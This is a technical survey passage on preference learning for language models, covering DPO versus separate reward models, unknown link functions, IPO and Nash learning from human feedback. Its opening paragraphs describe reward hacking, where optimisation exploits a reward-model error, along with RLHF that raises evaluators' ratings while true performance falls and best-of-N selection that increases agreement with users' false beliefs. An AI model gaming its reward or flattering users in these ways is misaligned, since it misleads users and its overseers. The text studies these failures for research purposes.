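For example, suppose a response Z has a true reward of 0 and all others have a reward of 2. The reference policy produces Z once in 1,000 responses, and the reward model scores every response correctly except Z, which it scores 10. If the developer draws pairs from the reference policy, Z appears in only 0.2% of them, so the error barely affects accuracy on held-out pairs. Yet after training with β equal to 1, the policy produces Z 75% of the time, and its average true reward falls from 2 to 0.5.

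Raising β to 2 would cut Z's share to 5%, but the developer would also lose much of the benefit of training, because a genuine reward lead of 4 would multiply the odds of the better response by only 7.4 instead of 55.

Such errors can arise by chance even when the choice model is right. In 1,000 comparisons, Z would come up about twice and have a 1.4% chance of winning both. If there were 100 responses as bad as Z, each compared twice, there would be a 76% chance that at least one won both its comparisons. More data would correct these chance errors, but it may not correct errors that arise because the network or the choice model can't match all of people's choices. The fit gives rare comparisons little weight, however large the dataset.

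A trial with light optimisation may not reveal the problem. Suppose a system agrees with a user's false belief half the time. One in 20 of its agreeing responses scores above every correcting response, and the rest score below every correcting response. Picking the highest-scoring of 4 responses reduces agreement to 15%, but picking the highest-scoring of 32 raises it to 56%. Average scores did predict the direction of change in Shapira and colleagues' experiment with public reward models, where best-of-N increased agreement on prompts whose agreeing responses had the higher average score and reduced it on the others.

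*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes a counterexample by Song and colleagues (2024) in which a reward close to the true one corresponds to a policy far from the reference policy, but adds that it is unclear whether DPO would ever learn that reward. Zhang and Ying observed such a failure in training. Even with the correct link, reinforcement learning on a separate reward model steadily increased the learned reward while the true return fell below that of the starting policy. The test was severe because each method received only one new comparison between updates.

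Errors can also reach the policy through ordinary responses, if annotators consistently reward something the developer doesn't want. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which RLHF raised human evaluators' perception of performance by 9.4, while a measure of true performance fell by 1.8. Evaluators of the same kind would not have found the error by checking the trained system.

### A separate reward model or DPO

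The discussion so far has assumed that the policy can give every response any probability. A real network can't, so the choice between DPO and a separate reward model matters. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes a wrong model of people's preferences from a reward model too limited to express the true reward. DPO faces a version of the second problem, because its implicit reward is limited to what the policy can express.

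In the earlier three-answer example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the policy can raise the probability of either of the first two answers only by lowering the other's. A separate reward model doesn't have this constraint, so with enough data it learns all three rewards correctly. With β equal to 1, the best available policy then has an average reward of 1.42. If 50 of every 60 comparisons are between the first and third answers and the other 10 are split evenly between the other two pairs, DPO's policy has an average reward of 0.90, which is lower than the untrained policy's average of 1. Even if people compare all pairs equally often, DPO reaches only 1.17. DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward best matches people's choices, and that policy may not be the one with the best results.

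Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Same result | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Separate reward model at least as good | Either can be better |

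They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a small language model, using a public harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, training with a separate reward model did better than online DPO, but this result overstates the advantage because they used the true reward in place of the separate reward model. When they restricted the reward model instead, online DPO did better. Online DPO also did better when they restricted both, apparently because the reward model was too weak.

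Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has a harder task than a reward model of the same size, because it has to choose each word according to how good the finished response is likely to be, while the reward model only has to score the finished response. The policy may also need more data. In one constructed task where only k of d features matter, the error in a separate reward model's scores can shrink in proportion to k · log(d) / n, where n is the number of comparisons, but DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d / n. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, k · log(d) / n is about a third of d / n. The reward model's advantage depends on a fitting method that looks for a small set of relevant features, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't use.

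AuxDPO, the remedy in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, lets DPO account for rewards that the policy can't express. In the three-answer example, adding a bonus of 1.5 to the rewards of the first two answers wouldn't affect a small update, because the policy can only make one of them more likely by making the other less likely. Subtracting that bonus from the true rewards leaves −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express. AuxDPO adds a free number to each training response's score to absorb such bonuses, and penalises any part of these numbers that would affect the update. The theory holds when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference.

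In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge and reasoning. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The comparison didn't include a separate reward model, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap. Accuracy on these questions is also only an indirect measure of how well a system satisfies people's preferences.

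All of this assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, switching from DPO to a separate reward model doesn't correct the choice model, because both methods minimise the same loss. If both networks are flexible enough, the two methods learn the same wrong score differences and produce the same policy.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues instead that if a share γ of answers is random, DPO's error is proportional to γ, but a separate reward model's is only proportional to γ². The argument assumes that the reward model can represent a nearly correct reward. That isn't enough, because fitting will produce a different reward if that reward matches the noisy answers better. In the example with 20% random answers, a separate reward model could represent the true lead of 4, but it would still learn 2.05. Avoiding the error requires changing the assumption about the link,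 as Kallus does by leaving the link unknown.

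## Can one learn without knowing the link function?

When a fifth of answers are random, a Bradley–Terry fit shrinks a score difference of 4 to 2.05 because it uses the wrong link function to convert choice rates into score differences. A developer who doesn't know the right link function can still rely on larger score differences producing higher choice rates, as long as the same increasing link function applies to every pair.

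In the earlier example, A has a true score of 4, B has 3.6 and M has 1.8. People compared A with a baseline, M with the baseline, and B with M, and the fit ranked B above A. Without assuming a link, a developer can conclude that B is twice as far above the baseline as M is, because people chose B over M as often as they chose M over the baseline. But A could be anywhere above M, so the developer can't tell whether A or B is higher. If people also compare A with M, they choose A 82% of the time, compared with 79% for B over M. A must therefore be further above M than B is, whatever the link. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same four pairs also puts A ahead of B, but by less than 0.01.

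### How a policy defines an index

Kallus applies this idea to training a policy directly. His goal is the highest average reward among policies whose divergence from the reference policy stays within a fixed budget. With the KL divergence, the best policy has the same form as under a penalty, with β set to the value that uses up the budget. As in DPO, every candidate policy π therefore implies a difference in reward between two answers, up to a common scale:

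t(y, y′) = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − log[π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)]

If the candidate policies include the best one, people choose y over y′ with probability Ψ(t(y, y′)), where t is computed from that policy. Statisticians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the answers affect the choice only through one number, the index t. DPO assumes that Ψ is logistic. Kallus allows any increasing curve from 0 to 1, so Ψ can also account for an unknown inverse temperature. After training, he adjusts the scale until the policy's divergence matches the budget, which requires prompts but no further human comparisons.

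The best policy depends on the relative sizes of reward differences, which can be learned without knowing the link function because differences add up. If people choose A over B as often as they choose B over C, then the reward difference between A and C is twice that between A and B, and any other pair with the same choice rate as A and C has the same difference. Kallus proves that such relations determine all the differences up to a common factor if there are at least three answers to a prompt and the differences between answers are varied enough.

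Yes-or-no features may not provide that variety. In the earlier example, being correct added 8 to an answer's score and each worked example added 1, and every training answer had one worked example or none. Unequal answers could therefore differ only by 1, 7, 8 or 9. Without knowing the link, a developer could learn at most that correctness is worth more than two worked examples, because people prefer a correct answer without an example to an incorrect one with an example more often than they prefer one example to none when the answers are otherwise equal. Dropping the link assumption avoids the Bradley–Terry fit's mistake of ranking an incorrect answer with five examples above a correct one with none, but the developer still can't tell which of those two answers should rank higher.

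### Handling the unknown curve

Kallus develops three methods. One of them, profiled semiparametric preference optimisation (PSPO), sorts the comparisons by t for each candidate policy, fits the increasing curve that makes people's choices most probable, and keeps the policy whose curve gives the highest likelihood. PSPO finds the best policy with unlimited data, but Kallus does not prove how fast it approaches that policy as the data grows. It is also hard to train because the fitted curve is a series of steps, which gives little information about which way to adjust the policy.

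The orthogonalised version (OSPO) estimates the curve by local averaging. It predicts the probability of a choice at a given t from how often people made that choice in comparisons with similar values of t. A small error in the curve affects the policy only in proportion to the error's square, so estimating the curve need not slow learning much. But the estimated curve need not slope upwards, so a policy that reverses every preference can fit equally well. OSPO therefore checks afterwards whether t is positively correlated with people's choices, and reverses the sign of t if it isn't.

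The ranking version (RSPO) doesn't estimate a curve at all. If the link is increasing, surprising results should be concentrated among close contests. Let s be the value of t for the winner over the loser, so that s is negative when the policy implies that the wrong answer won. DPO's loss for comparison i is log(1 + e^(−s_i)), with its scale included in s. The practical form of RSPO takes two comparisons at a time and uses

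log(1 + e^(−s_i − s_j))

Suppose s is 3 in one comparison and −1 in another. DPO's loss on the second is 1.31, but the joint loss is 0.13 because the surprising result came from the comparison where s is closer to zero. The joint loss uses a logistic function as a smooth substitute for a step, so Kallus's theorem about exact ranking doesn't cover it.

His error bounds are also better for OSPO than for exact ranking. For simple classes of policy, OSPO's bound shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. For one richer class, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons with OSPO and 4,096 times as many with ranking. These are upper bounds, so ranking may do much better in practice than its bound suggests.

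To test the methods, Kallus averaged two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. At the largest shift, an answer with a lead of 0.5 won 51% of the time and one with a lead of 2 won 94%, compared with 88% and nearly 100% without the shift. In simulations with ten possible answers and 1,000 comparisons, DPO earned less reward as the shift grew. RSPO also declined, though it gave some protection at small shifts. PSPO did less well but was roughly stable, and OSPO did best throughout. Kallus built the true reward from a policy in the class, which favoured these methods because the best policy was always available.

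Kallus also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 simulated comparisons. DPO again got worse as the link function departed from the logistic. RSPO was the most stable of the new methods, while PSPO and OSPO gave noisy results. Kallus treats this as a qualitative illustration because he ran only four repetitions.

All three methods need only one label per pair, but they assume a common score and one link for all prompts and people. They also need comparisons that cover the reference policy's answers, which can be obtained by drawing answers independently from that policy. The earlier example with a hard-to-judge technical answer violates the single-link assumption. The technical answer beat the short one, but the short one beat the poor answer more often than the technical one did, and no common increasing link allows both results. Pooling people who want different things can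 cause the same problem.

Kallus considers a weaker assumption, under which the link can vary between pairs as long as the better answer wins more than half the time. The technical answer would then rank first. But people's choices would show only which answer is better, not by how much, which is generally not enough to determine the best policy when rewards are flexible. Even if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the classic estimator needs about eight times as many comparisons to halve the error in the weights.

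### Voting on changes to a policy

Sign-SZPO, Zhang and Ying's method for agents that act over many steps, estimates neither a reward nor a link function. In each round, it adds a small random change to all the policy's parameters. People then compare N pairs of batches, each with D runs from the old policy and D runs from the changed one. If the changed policy wins most of the comparisons, the method moves the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise it moves them in the opposite direction, which should improve the policy because a small change has a nearly linear effect.

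The method assumes that people's choices between batches depend on the batches' average returns through a single link function. This function must be increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope where the returns are equal. The policy's value must also change smoothly with its parameters. The returns don't have to be sums of per-step rewards.

Comparing batches of runs matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a cautious policy always earns 1, while a risky one earns 5 with probability 40% and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. If people almost always choose the higher return, they prefer the risky policy in only 40% of comparisons between single runs, but in 79% of comparisons between batches of five. A developer who knew the link function could instead estimate the difference in return for each pair of runs and average those differences. Zhang and Ying acknowledge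 that people may be unable to average the returns in a large batch accurately.

They prove that the method approaches a policy that small changes would barely improve, though it may not be the best policy overall. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the remaining slope of the value is

√d · [√(H / T) + 1 / (√F′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D]

where d is the number of parameters, H the length of an episode, T the number of rounds and F′(0) the slope of the link at zero. The last term, ε_D, is the smallest difference in value that people can reliably detect from batches of D runs, and it is at most of order H / √D. Halving the first term takes four times as many rounds. Halving the second takes 16 times as many comparisons per round, and the third can require batches 16 times as large. The factor √d is also a concern for language models, since it is about 32,000 for a model with a billion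 parameters.

When simulated choices followed a linear link, Sign-SZPO's average return was 15% higher than ZPG's on HalfCheetah and 6% higher on Hopper. ZPG is a similar method that assumes a logistic link. Each round of these tests used only one comparison, between one run and another, far below the large N and D in the theory. Zhang and Ying attribute the good results to the robots' mostly predictable movements.

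The experiment may also be weak evidence of how much knowing the link helps. With one answer, the observed choice rate is either 0 or 1, so inverting the logistic function can only give a step of fixed size in either direction. If ZPG also worked from single answers, the two methods differed only in the size of their steps.

### Scores from wins and losses

A developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers needs to rank them correctly, even if the gaps between their scores are wrong. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) therefore replace the Bradley–Terry fit with ordinary classification in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper. They label each answer in the data as a winner or a loser, ignore which answer it was compared with, and train a classifier to predict the label. An answer's score is the classifier's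 log-odds that it wins. Any standard classifier works, including one based on decision trees.

This gives the right order under any strictly increasing link if each answer's opponent is drawn independently from the same distribution. A better answer is then more likely to beat any given opponent, so it is more likely to win overall. The sizes of the score differences may still be wrong.

The method can fail when some answers face stronger opponents than others. Suppose four answers have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, people follow the Bradley–Terry model, and they compare only neighbours in this order. A Bradley–Terry fit recovers the scores. But the second and third answers each win half their comparisons, so a classifier that fits a separate score to each answer ranks them equally, although people prefer the second to the third 73% of the time. If people compare the top two answers twice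 as often as the other neighbours, the second answer's win rate falls to 42%, and the classifier ranks it below the third.

Because a classifier doesn't use pairs, the two answers in a comparison need not respond to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues found that comparing answers to different prompts improved the results, mainly when answers to the same prompt were too similar. However, their labels came from a public reward model, which gives every answer a number whatever the prompt. People may have no consistent way to compare a good recipe with a good explanation of tax law.

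### Two corrections that use the reference policy

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* keeps the Bradley–Terry model but makes the fit less dependent on chance. The developer first trains a second, more flexible model to predict people's choices. The new loss is then

logistic loss on people's answers − predicted loss on the same pairs + predicted loss on fresh pairs from the reference policy

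where the predicted loss is the average logistic loss if the second model is right about how people choose. If the developer knows the reference policy, the last two terms cancel on average, however wrong the second model is.

With unlimited data, the method therefore reaches the same best Bradley–Terry fit as before. In the three-answer example, it would still rank B first when people compare all pairs equally often. The fresh pairs do help correct for the mix of pairs in the dataset, for example when it happens to contain too many comparisons between B and C. When the Bradley–Terry model is true, that mix doesn't affect the best fit, so the method has no advantage in large samples. On the HH dataset, its responses beat those of nine other methods in 53% to 98% of comparisons, so it was barely ahead of the strongest.

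A doubly robust method can correct for a wrong preference model altogether, but it has a different goal. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, look for the policy whose answers most often beat the reference policy's. They combine a preference model ĝ, which predicts the probability that one answer beats another, with an estimate π̂_ref of the reference policy. Their estimate of a new policy's win rate is the average of

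ĝ(new answer, answer in the data) + ½ · [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · [z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two answers in a comparison, z is 1 if y₁ won and 0 otherwise, and w(y) = π(y | x) / π̂_ref(y | x). The first term is the preference model's prediction. The second corrects that prediction using the model's errors on real comparisons, with more weight on answers that the new policy gives more often than the estimated reference policy does.

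For example, suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, the new policy always gives A, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. The new policy's true win rate is 65%, because the reference policy also gives A half the time, and the new policy wins half of those comparisons. If the preference model predicts that people prefer A to B only 60% of the time, the estimate from that model alone is 55%, and the correction raises it to 65%. If the preference model is right but the developer thinks the reference policy gives A 80% of the time, the average correction is zero, so the estimate is still 65%. If both errors occur, the estimate is about 61%.

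So the method works as long as either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. A developer who generated the answers knows the reference policy and can use a Bradley–Terry preference model even if it is badly wrong. Someone who downloaded a dataset from an unknown mixture of systems doesn't know the reference policy, and so has less protection if the preference model is wrong.

The method doesn't assume a common score or link, and it needs only one label per pair. But it requires the two answers to be independent draws from the reference policy, and the weights w to be bounded. The second condition is hard to meet for text. If a new policy makes each of 100 words in an answer 5% more likely, the answer's weight is about 130, and a few unusual choices can dominate the estimate. Xu and colleagues cap the weights in practice, which makes training more stable but weakens the correction.

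Double robustness also does not determine whose preferences should count. A policy's win rate against the reference is an average of Borda scores. In the three-answer example, the method would therefore choose B when the reference policy gives all three answers equally often. In the 70/30 population, it would choose X, although Y has the higher average utility.

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on generated film reviews, with simulated preferences and a true win rate of 68.1%. They used random numbers as the wrong preference model and a language model without the fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy. The error was large when both were wrong and barely fell beyond 800 comparisons, but it was much smaller when either one was right.

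They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using an inaccurate reference policy. With GPT-4o as the judge, their method won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. The highest figure was against IPO, which has the same underlying goal, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. In a dialogue task, their method with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with standard reinforcement learning and did about as well as DPO.

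### The cost when Bradley–Terry is true

How much information a developer loses by not assuming a link depends on the features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features whose differences are elliptically symmetric, knowing the link doesn't help, in large samples, in learning the proportions between the weights. Leaving the link unknown doesn't help either, because a logistic fit already gets those proportions right. The link matters much more with a few yes-or-no features, where not assuming one loses the most information and assuming the wrong one can do the most damage. If people followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a logistic fit could in principle recover the 8-to-1 ratio between correctness and worked examples, which a method with no known link never could.

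In experiments, not knowing the link function often reduced performance only slightly. When the link was logistic, all of Kallus's methods did well with 1,000 comparisons, and with Qwen3 they performed about as well as DPO. Sign-SZPO's return was 8% below ZPG's on HalfCheetah and 1% below it on Hopper, and the confidence intervals overlapped in both cases.

Classification did better than the Bradley–Terry fit in most of Sun and colleagues' experiments, which covered six language models and more than 12,000 runs. They judged each reward model by the quality of the answer it picked from 500. With 40,000 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' results worsened less as labels became noisier. With noisier labels, the classifiers also stayed ahead as the number of comparisons fell to 5,000. But the simulated annotators made mistakes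 at exactly the rates a logistic link implies, so a wrong link can't explain the classifiers' advantage. The results suggest that classification can be easier to fit with noisy data, but they aren't evidence that it copes better with a false choice model.

In theory, the doubly robust method may do better than a separate reward model or DPO even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. Xu and colleagues' bound on its lost reward contains the product of the errors in the reward model and the reference policy, which is only 1% if both errors are 10%. The corresponding bounds contain the full reward error for a separate reward model and the full reference policy error for DPO. However, the bounds leave out constants that grow with the weights w, so the advantage could disappear when the new policy is far from the reference.

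OSPO also requires extra computation because it has to re-estimate the link whenever the policy changes. To reduce this, Kallus suggests training an initial policy, estimating the link once from its values of t, and then training again with that link fixed. The second stage would be as simple as DPO with a different link. He has not proved how well this works, and a poor initial policy could give a poor estimate of the link.

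## What do methods that give up a single reward score optimise instead?

Kallus leaves the link function unknown, and Assmus and colleagues train without a separate reward model, but both still assume that differences in an underlying score explain people's choices. No such scores exist in the three-answer example, where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 55%. A developer can instead start from the pairwise preference function, which is the table of these probabilities, and judge a policy by how often people prefer its answers to another policy's.

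### Beating a fixed opponent

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains a policy to beat a fixed opponent as often as possible. Let μ be the distribution from which the developer draws answers for comparison, and let p(y, μ) be the probability that people choose y over a random answer from μ. IPO maximises

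E[p(y, μ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the usual penalised objective with a win probability in place of the reward, so it has the same kind of exact solution:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y, μ) / β)

To turn this into a loss, let h(y, y′) be log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − log[π(y′) / π_ref(y′)]. The solution requires, for every two answers,

h(y, y′) = [p(y, μ) − p(y′, μ)] / β

The developer can't compute the right-hand side, because most answers appear in only one comparison. But if both answers are independent draws from μ, the developer can use the result of that comparison instead, minimising the average of (h − I/β)², where I is 1 if y wins and 0 otherwise. When the square is expanded, the only term that depends on both the policy and people's choices is the average of h · I. Since h is a term for y minus a term for y′, and each answer's opponent is a random draw from μ, replacing I with p(y, μ)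 − p(y′, μ) doesn't change this average. The two losses therefore lead to the same policy.

Each comparison counts in both orders, which gives (h − 1/β)² + h² for a winner y_w and a loser y_l. Apart from a constant, this is twice

(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))²

IPO aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser and penalises gaps above or below it, whereas DPO's logistic loss always falls as the gap grows.

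The difference matters most when people nearly always agree. Suppose the reference policy and μ both give answers A and B equally often. The table shows how often the trained policy gives A. The two methods scale their penalties differently. When people choose A 80% of the time, a β of 0.22 in IPO has about the same effect as a β of 1 in DPO.

| People choose A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 0.22 | IPO, β = 2.2 |
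|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 51% | 61% | 51% |
| 80% | 80% | 53% | 80% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 90% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 56% |

If people always choose answer A over answer B, DPO trains the policy never to give B, however large the penalty β for moving away from the reference policy. Unanimous choices are common in small samples, since an answer that wins 80% of the time has a 51% chance of winning three comparisons in a row. Azar and colleagues trained policies on one comparison for each pair of three answers. DPO learned to give only the winning answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when β was larger. They suggest that a separate reward model suffers less from this problem because developers regularise it, which keeps its scores from reaching the extreme values that would fit the data best.

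IPO changes how far the policy moves, but with unlimited data it favours the same answers as DPO. Shirali and colleagues point out that IPO's objective is the same Borda score by which DPO ranks answers. In the three-answer example, both methods favour B when people compare all pairs equally often. This casts doubt on a result from Azar and colleagues, who tested the methods on four answers. The fourth answer beat each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beat the second 99% of the time and lost to the other two 75% of the time. With β equal to 0.1, they report that IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO the first, and they attribute this difference to the 99% win rate. But the fourth answer has the highest Borda score and even the highest average log-odds, so DPO should favour it too, given evenly sampled comparisons and unlimited data. The difference more likely came from the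 particular sample or from training.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can meet IPO's target and still make the loser more likely than the winner, if the reference policy favours the loser strongly enough. With β equal to 0.22, meeting the target multiplies the winner's probability relative to the loser's by about 9.7, so a loser that started 20 times as likely as the winner is still about twice as likely. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference, but this result may surprise a developer who expects a perfect fit to reproduce people's choices. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a more serious problem, which DPO shares. The loss depends on the policy only through the ratio between the two compared answers' probabilities, so if nobody compares a third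 answer, the loss is the same whether the policy gives that answer 1% of the time or 99%.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small problems like these. IPO did worst of the seven variants of DPO in Xu and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries.

### A policy that no other policy beats

The answer IPO favours depends on μ, the distribution from which the competing answers are drawn. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's exact solution to separate the effect of μ from that of the reference policy. In the three-answer example, IPO, like DPO, favours A instead of B when C is rare enough in μ.

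Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, remove the fixed opponent. They look for the policy that does best against whichever policy beats it most often:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

One approach sets up a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose answer people prefer wins. Neither player has an advantage, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem some policy wins at least half the time against every rival. The goal is to find that policy, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying this goal, but voting theorists had proposed the same solution decades earlier.

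If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. A policy that always gives the Condorcet winner beats every other policy more than half the time, so no other policy can be an equilibrium. In the three-answer example, the equilibrium policy therefore always answers A.

When majorities form a cycle, the equilibrium is a mixture of answers. Suppose A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 97% and C beats A 52%. Let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C in the mixture. At equilibrium, each answer must win half the time against the mixture, or the other player could gain by giving it more often. A's advantage over B must therefore cancel its disadvantage against C, so 0.17b = 0.02c. B's advantage over C must likewise cancel its disadvantage against A, so 0.47c = 0.17a. Together with a + b + c = 1, these equations give 71% for A, 3% for B and 26% for C.

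The three sets of choices below have different equilibria, but a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same scores for all three, with B first, and IPO with equal sampling produces the same policy for each.

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 75% | 70% | Always B |
| 60% | 90% | 55% | Always A |
| 67% | 97% | 48% | A 71%, B 3%, C 26% |

The last row also shows the drawbacks of mixtures. People who ask the same question twice may get different answers, and a quarter of the time they get C, although 97% of people prefer B to C. The mixture guarantees that no rival wins more than half the time, but a policy that always gave A would lose to C only 52% of the time, which many developers would accept.

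Munos and colleagues think a mixture can better reflect a diverse population. Their example has three responses and three nearly equal groups. Each group prefers one response to another and is otherwise indifferent, and together these preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time and changes smoothly with the sizes of the groups. Maximising a fitted reward without a penalty instead selects one response, and a tiny change in group sizes can switch it to another. With the usual penalty, however, the policy would stay very close to the reference policy, because the fitted rewards are almost equal, and it would also change smoothly. The equilibrium also isn't always diverse, since it gives X every time if 51% of people always prefer X to Y and the rest prefer Y.

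In practice, Munos and colleagues also penalise both players for departing from the reference policy. The equilibrium is then unique, and it satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y, π) / β)

This is IPO's solution with the policy as its own opponent. In the three-answer example, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, IPO gives A 36% of the time, B 59% and C 5%, while the equilibrium gives A 59%, B 32% and C 9%.

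### Learning by self-play

A natural way to find the equilibrium is self-play, which trains the policy against itself. The policy generates two answers, a preference model or a person picks one, and training makes the winner more likely. Wu and colleagues proposed SPPO (self-play preference optimisation) for language models in 2024. Each round, it multiplies the probability of each answer y by exp(η · p(y, π_t)), where η is the step size and p(y, π_t) is the probability that y beats an answer from the current policy π_t. To do this with a neural network, SPPO fits log[π(y) / π_t(y)] to η · (p(y, π_t) − ½) by least squares. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that IPO also becomes a form of self-play if the developer keeps drawing new pairs from the current policy.

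Simple self-play can cycle. In the cyclic example, C gains as A becomes common, then B gains as C becomes common, then A gains again. The average of all the policies so far can approach the equilibrium even if the latest policy doesn't, and *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes such a guarantee for a self-play method by Swamy and colleagues. But averaging large language models this way means storing many copies, which takes a lot of space.

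Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by changing the opponent. In each round, it mixes the current and reference policies by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities, then raises the probability of answers that beat this mixture. Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds the divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8 / [β²(T + 1)]. With β equal to 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds. The proof assumes that the policy can set each answer's probability freely and that the preference function is known exactly. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts related methods to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and assumes that preferences depend only on the finished image.

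Munos and colleagues tested several opponents on summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the results.

| Training | Weight of starting model in the opponent | Wins against starting model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD | 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD | 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD | 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
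| Fixed opponent | 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy trained only to beat the starting model beat it least often. This is probably because decent summaries already beat the starting model almost every time, so better ones hardly raise the win rate and the penalty outweighs the gain. Against a stronger opponent, the win rate has more room to rise.

The results are weaker evidence that Nash learning beats RLHF. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, cite this experiment among others for the claim that methods based on pairwise preferences consistently do better on short problems. But Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that one method is superior. Their RLHF policy relied on a reward model and their other policies on a preference model, so either model's quality could explain the differences.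 They also didn't tune the methods separately or include DPO.

### Winning more often or earning more reward

Even if the Bradley–Terry model is true, winning as often as possible isn't always the same as maximising reward. Both goals lead to the same answer if a policy can give any answer, because the highest-scoring answer also beats every other answer more than half the time. They can conflict when a policy's results vary.

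Suppose a steady robot always earns 2 per step, while an erratic one earns 10 on 30% of its steps and nothing on the rest. The erratic robot earns more on average, 3 per step. But if people compare a random moment from each robot and follow the Bradley–Terry model, they choose the erratic robot's moment with probability

0.3 × σ(8) + 0.7 × σ(−2) = 0.38

The steady robot therefore wins 62% of the time. The logistic curve is almost flat at large leads, so a lead of 8 gives only a slightly higher chance of winning than a lead of 4.

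Limits on a policy can have the same effect. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. The policy gets its highest average reward, about 0.73, by giving the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third. Always giving the third response has an average reward of 0.69, but it is preferred to that mixture 50.5% of the time.

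Colaço Carr and colleagues study this difference in problems that go on indefinitely. Their model, the Markov decision contest, compares single moments, each consisting of a state and an action. A policy is optimal if, averaged over the long run, people like its moments at least as much as those of any other policy. They point out that the solution can differ from the policy with the highest reward if the payoffs are Bradley–Terry win probabilities. To fix this, they fit the log-odds of each comparison and use those as the payoffs, which equal the reward differences when the Bradley–Terry model is true. In the robot example, the erratic robot's average payoff is then 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 2 = 1, which equals its lead in average reward.

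Using log-odds as payoffs also allows cycles, because the log-odds don't have to come from scores. But it changes the equilibrium, reducing C's share from 26% to 17% in the cyclic three-answer example. It also brings back the sensitivity to near-certain choices that IPO avoids, since an answer that never loses has infinite log-odds.

Allowing cyclic preferences adds little computation. Under standard conditions on the environment, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy needs to consider only the current state, and that a linear program can find it in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. Both results also hold for ordinary reward maximisation. For larger problems, they propose an algorithm whose distance from the optimum falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the distance takes four times as many rounds.

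They tested this algorithm on 13 simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. It learned significantly faster than Swamy and colleagues' self-play method in six of the 11 tasks with ordinary rewards, and slower in one. It also learned faster in both tasks with cyclic preferences. In one of these, a tall walker beat a fast one, a fast one beat a stable one, and a stable one beat a tall one, so the best policy spent a third of its time on each. Programs supplied all the preferences. Comparing separate moments also leaves out their order, so this approach can't represent the preferences of someone who wants a robot to walk quickly and then stop.

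### What majorities leave out

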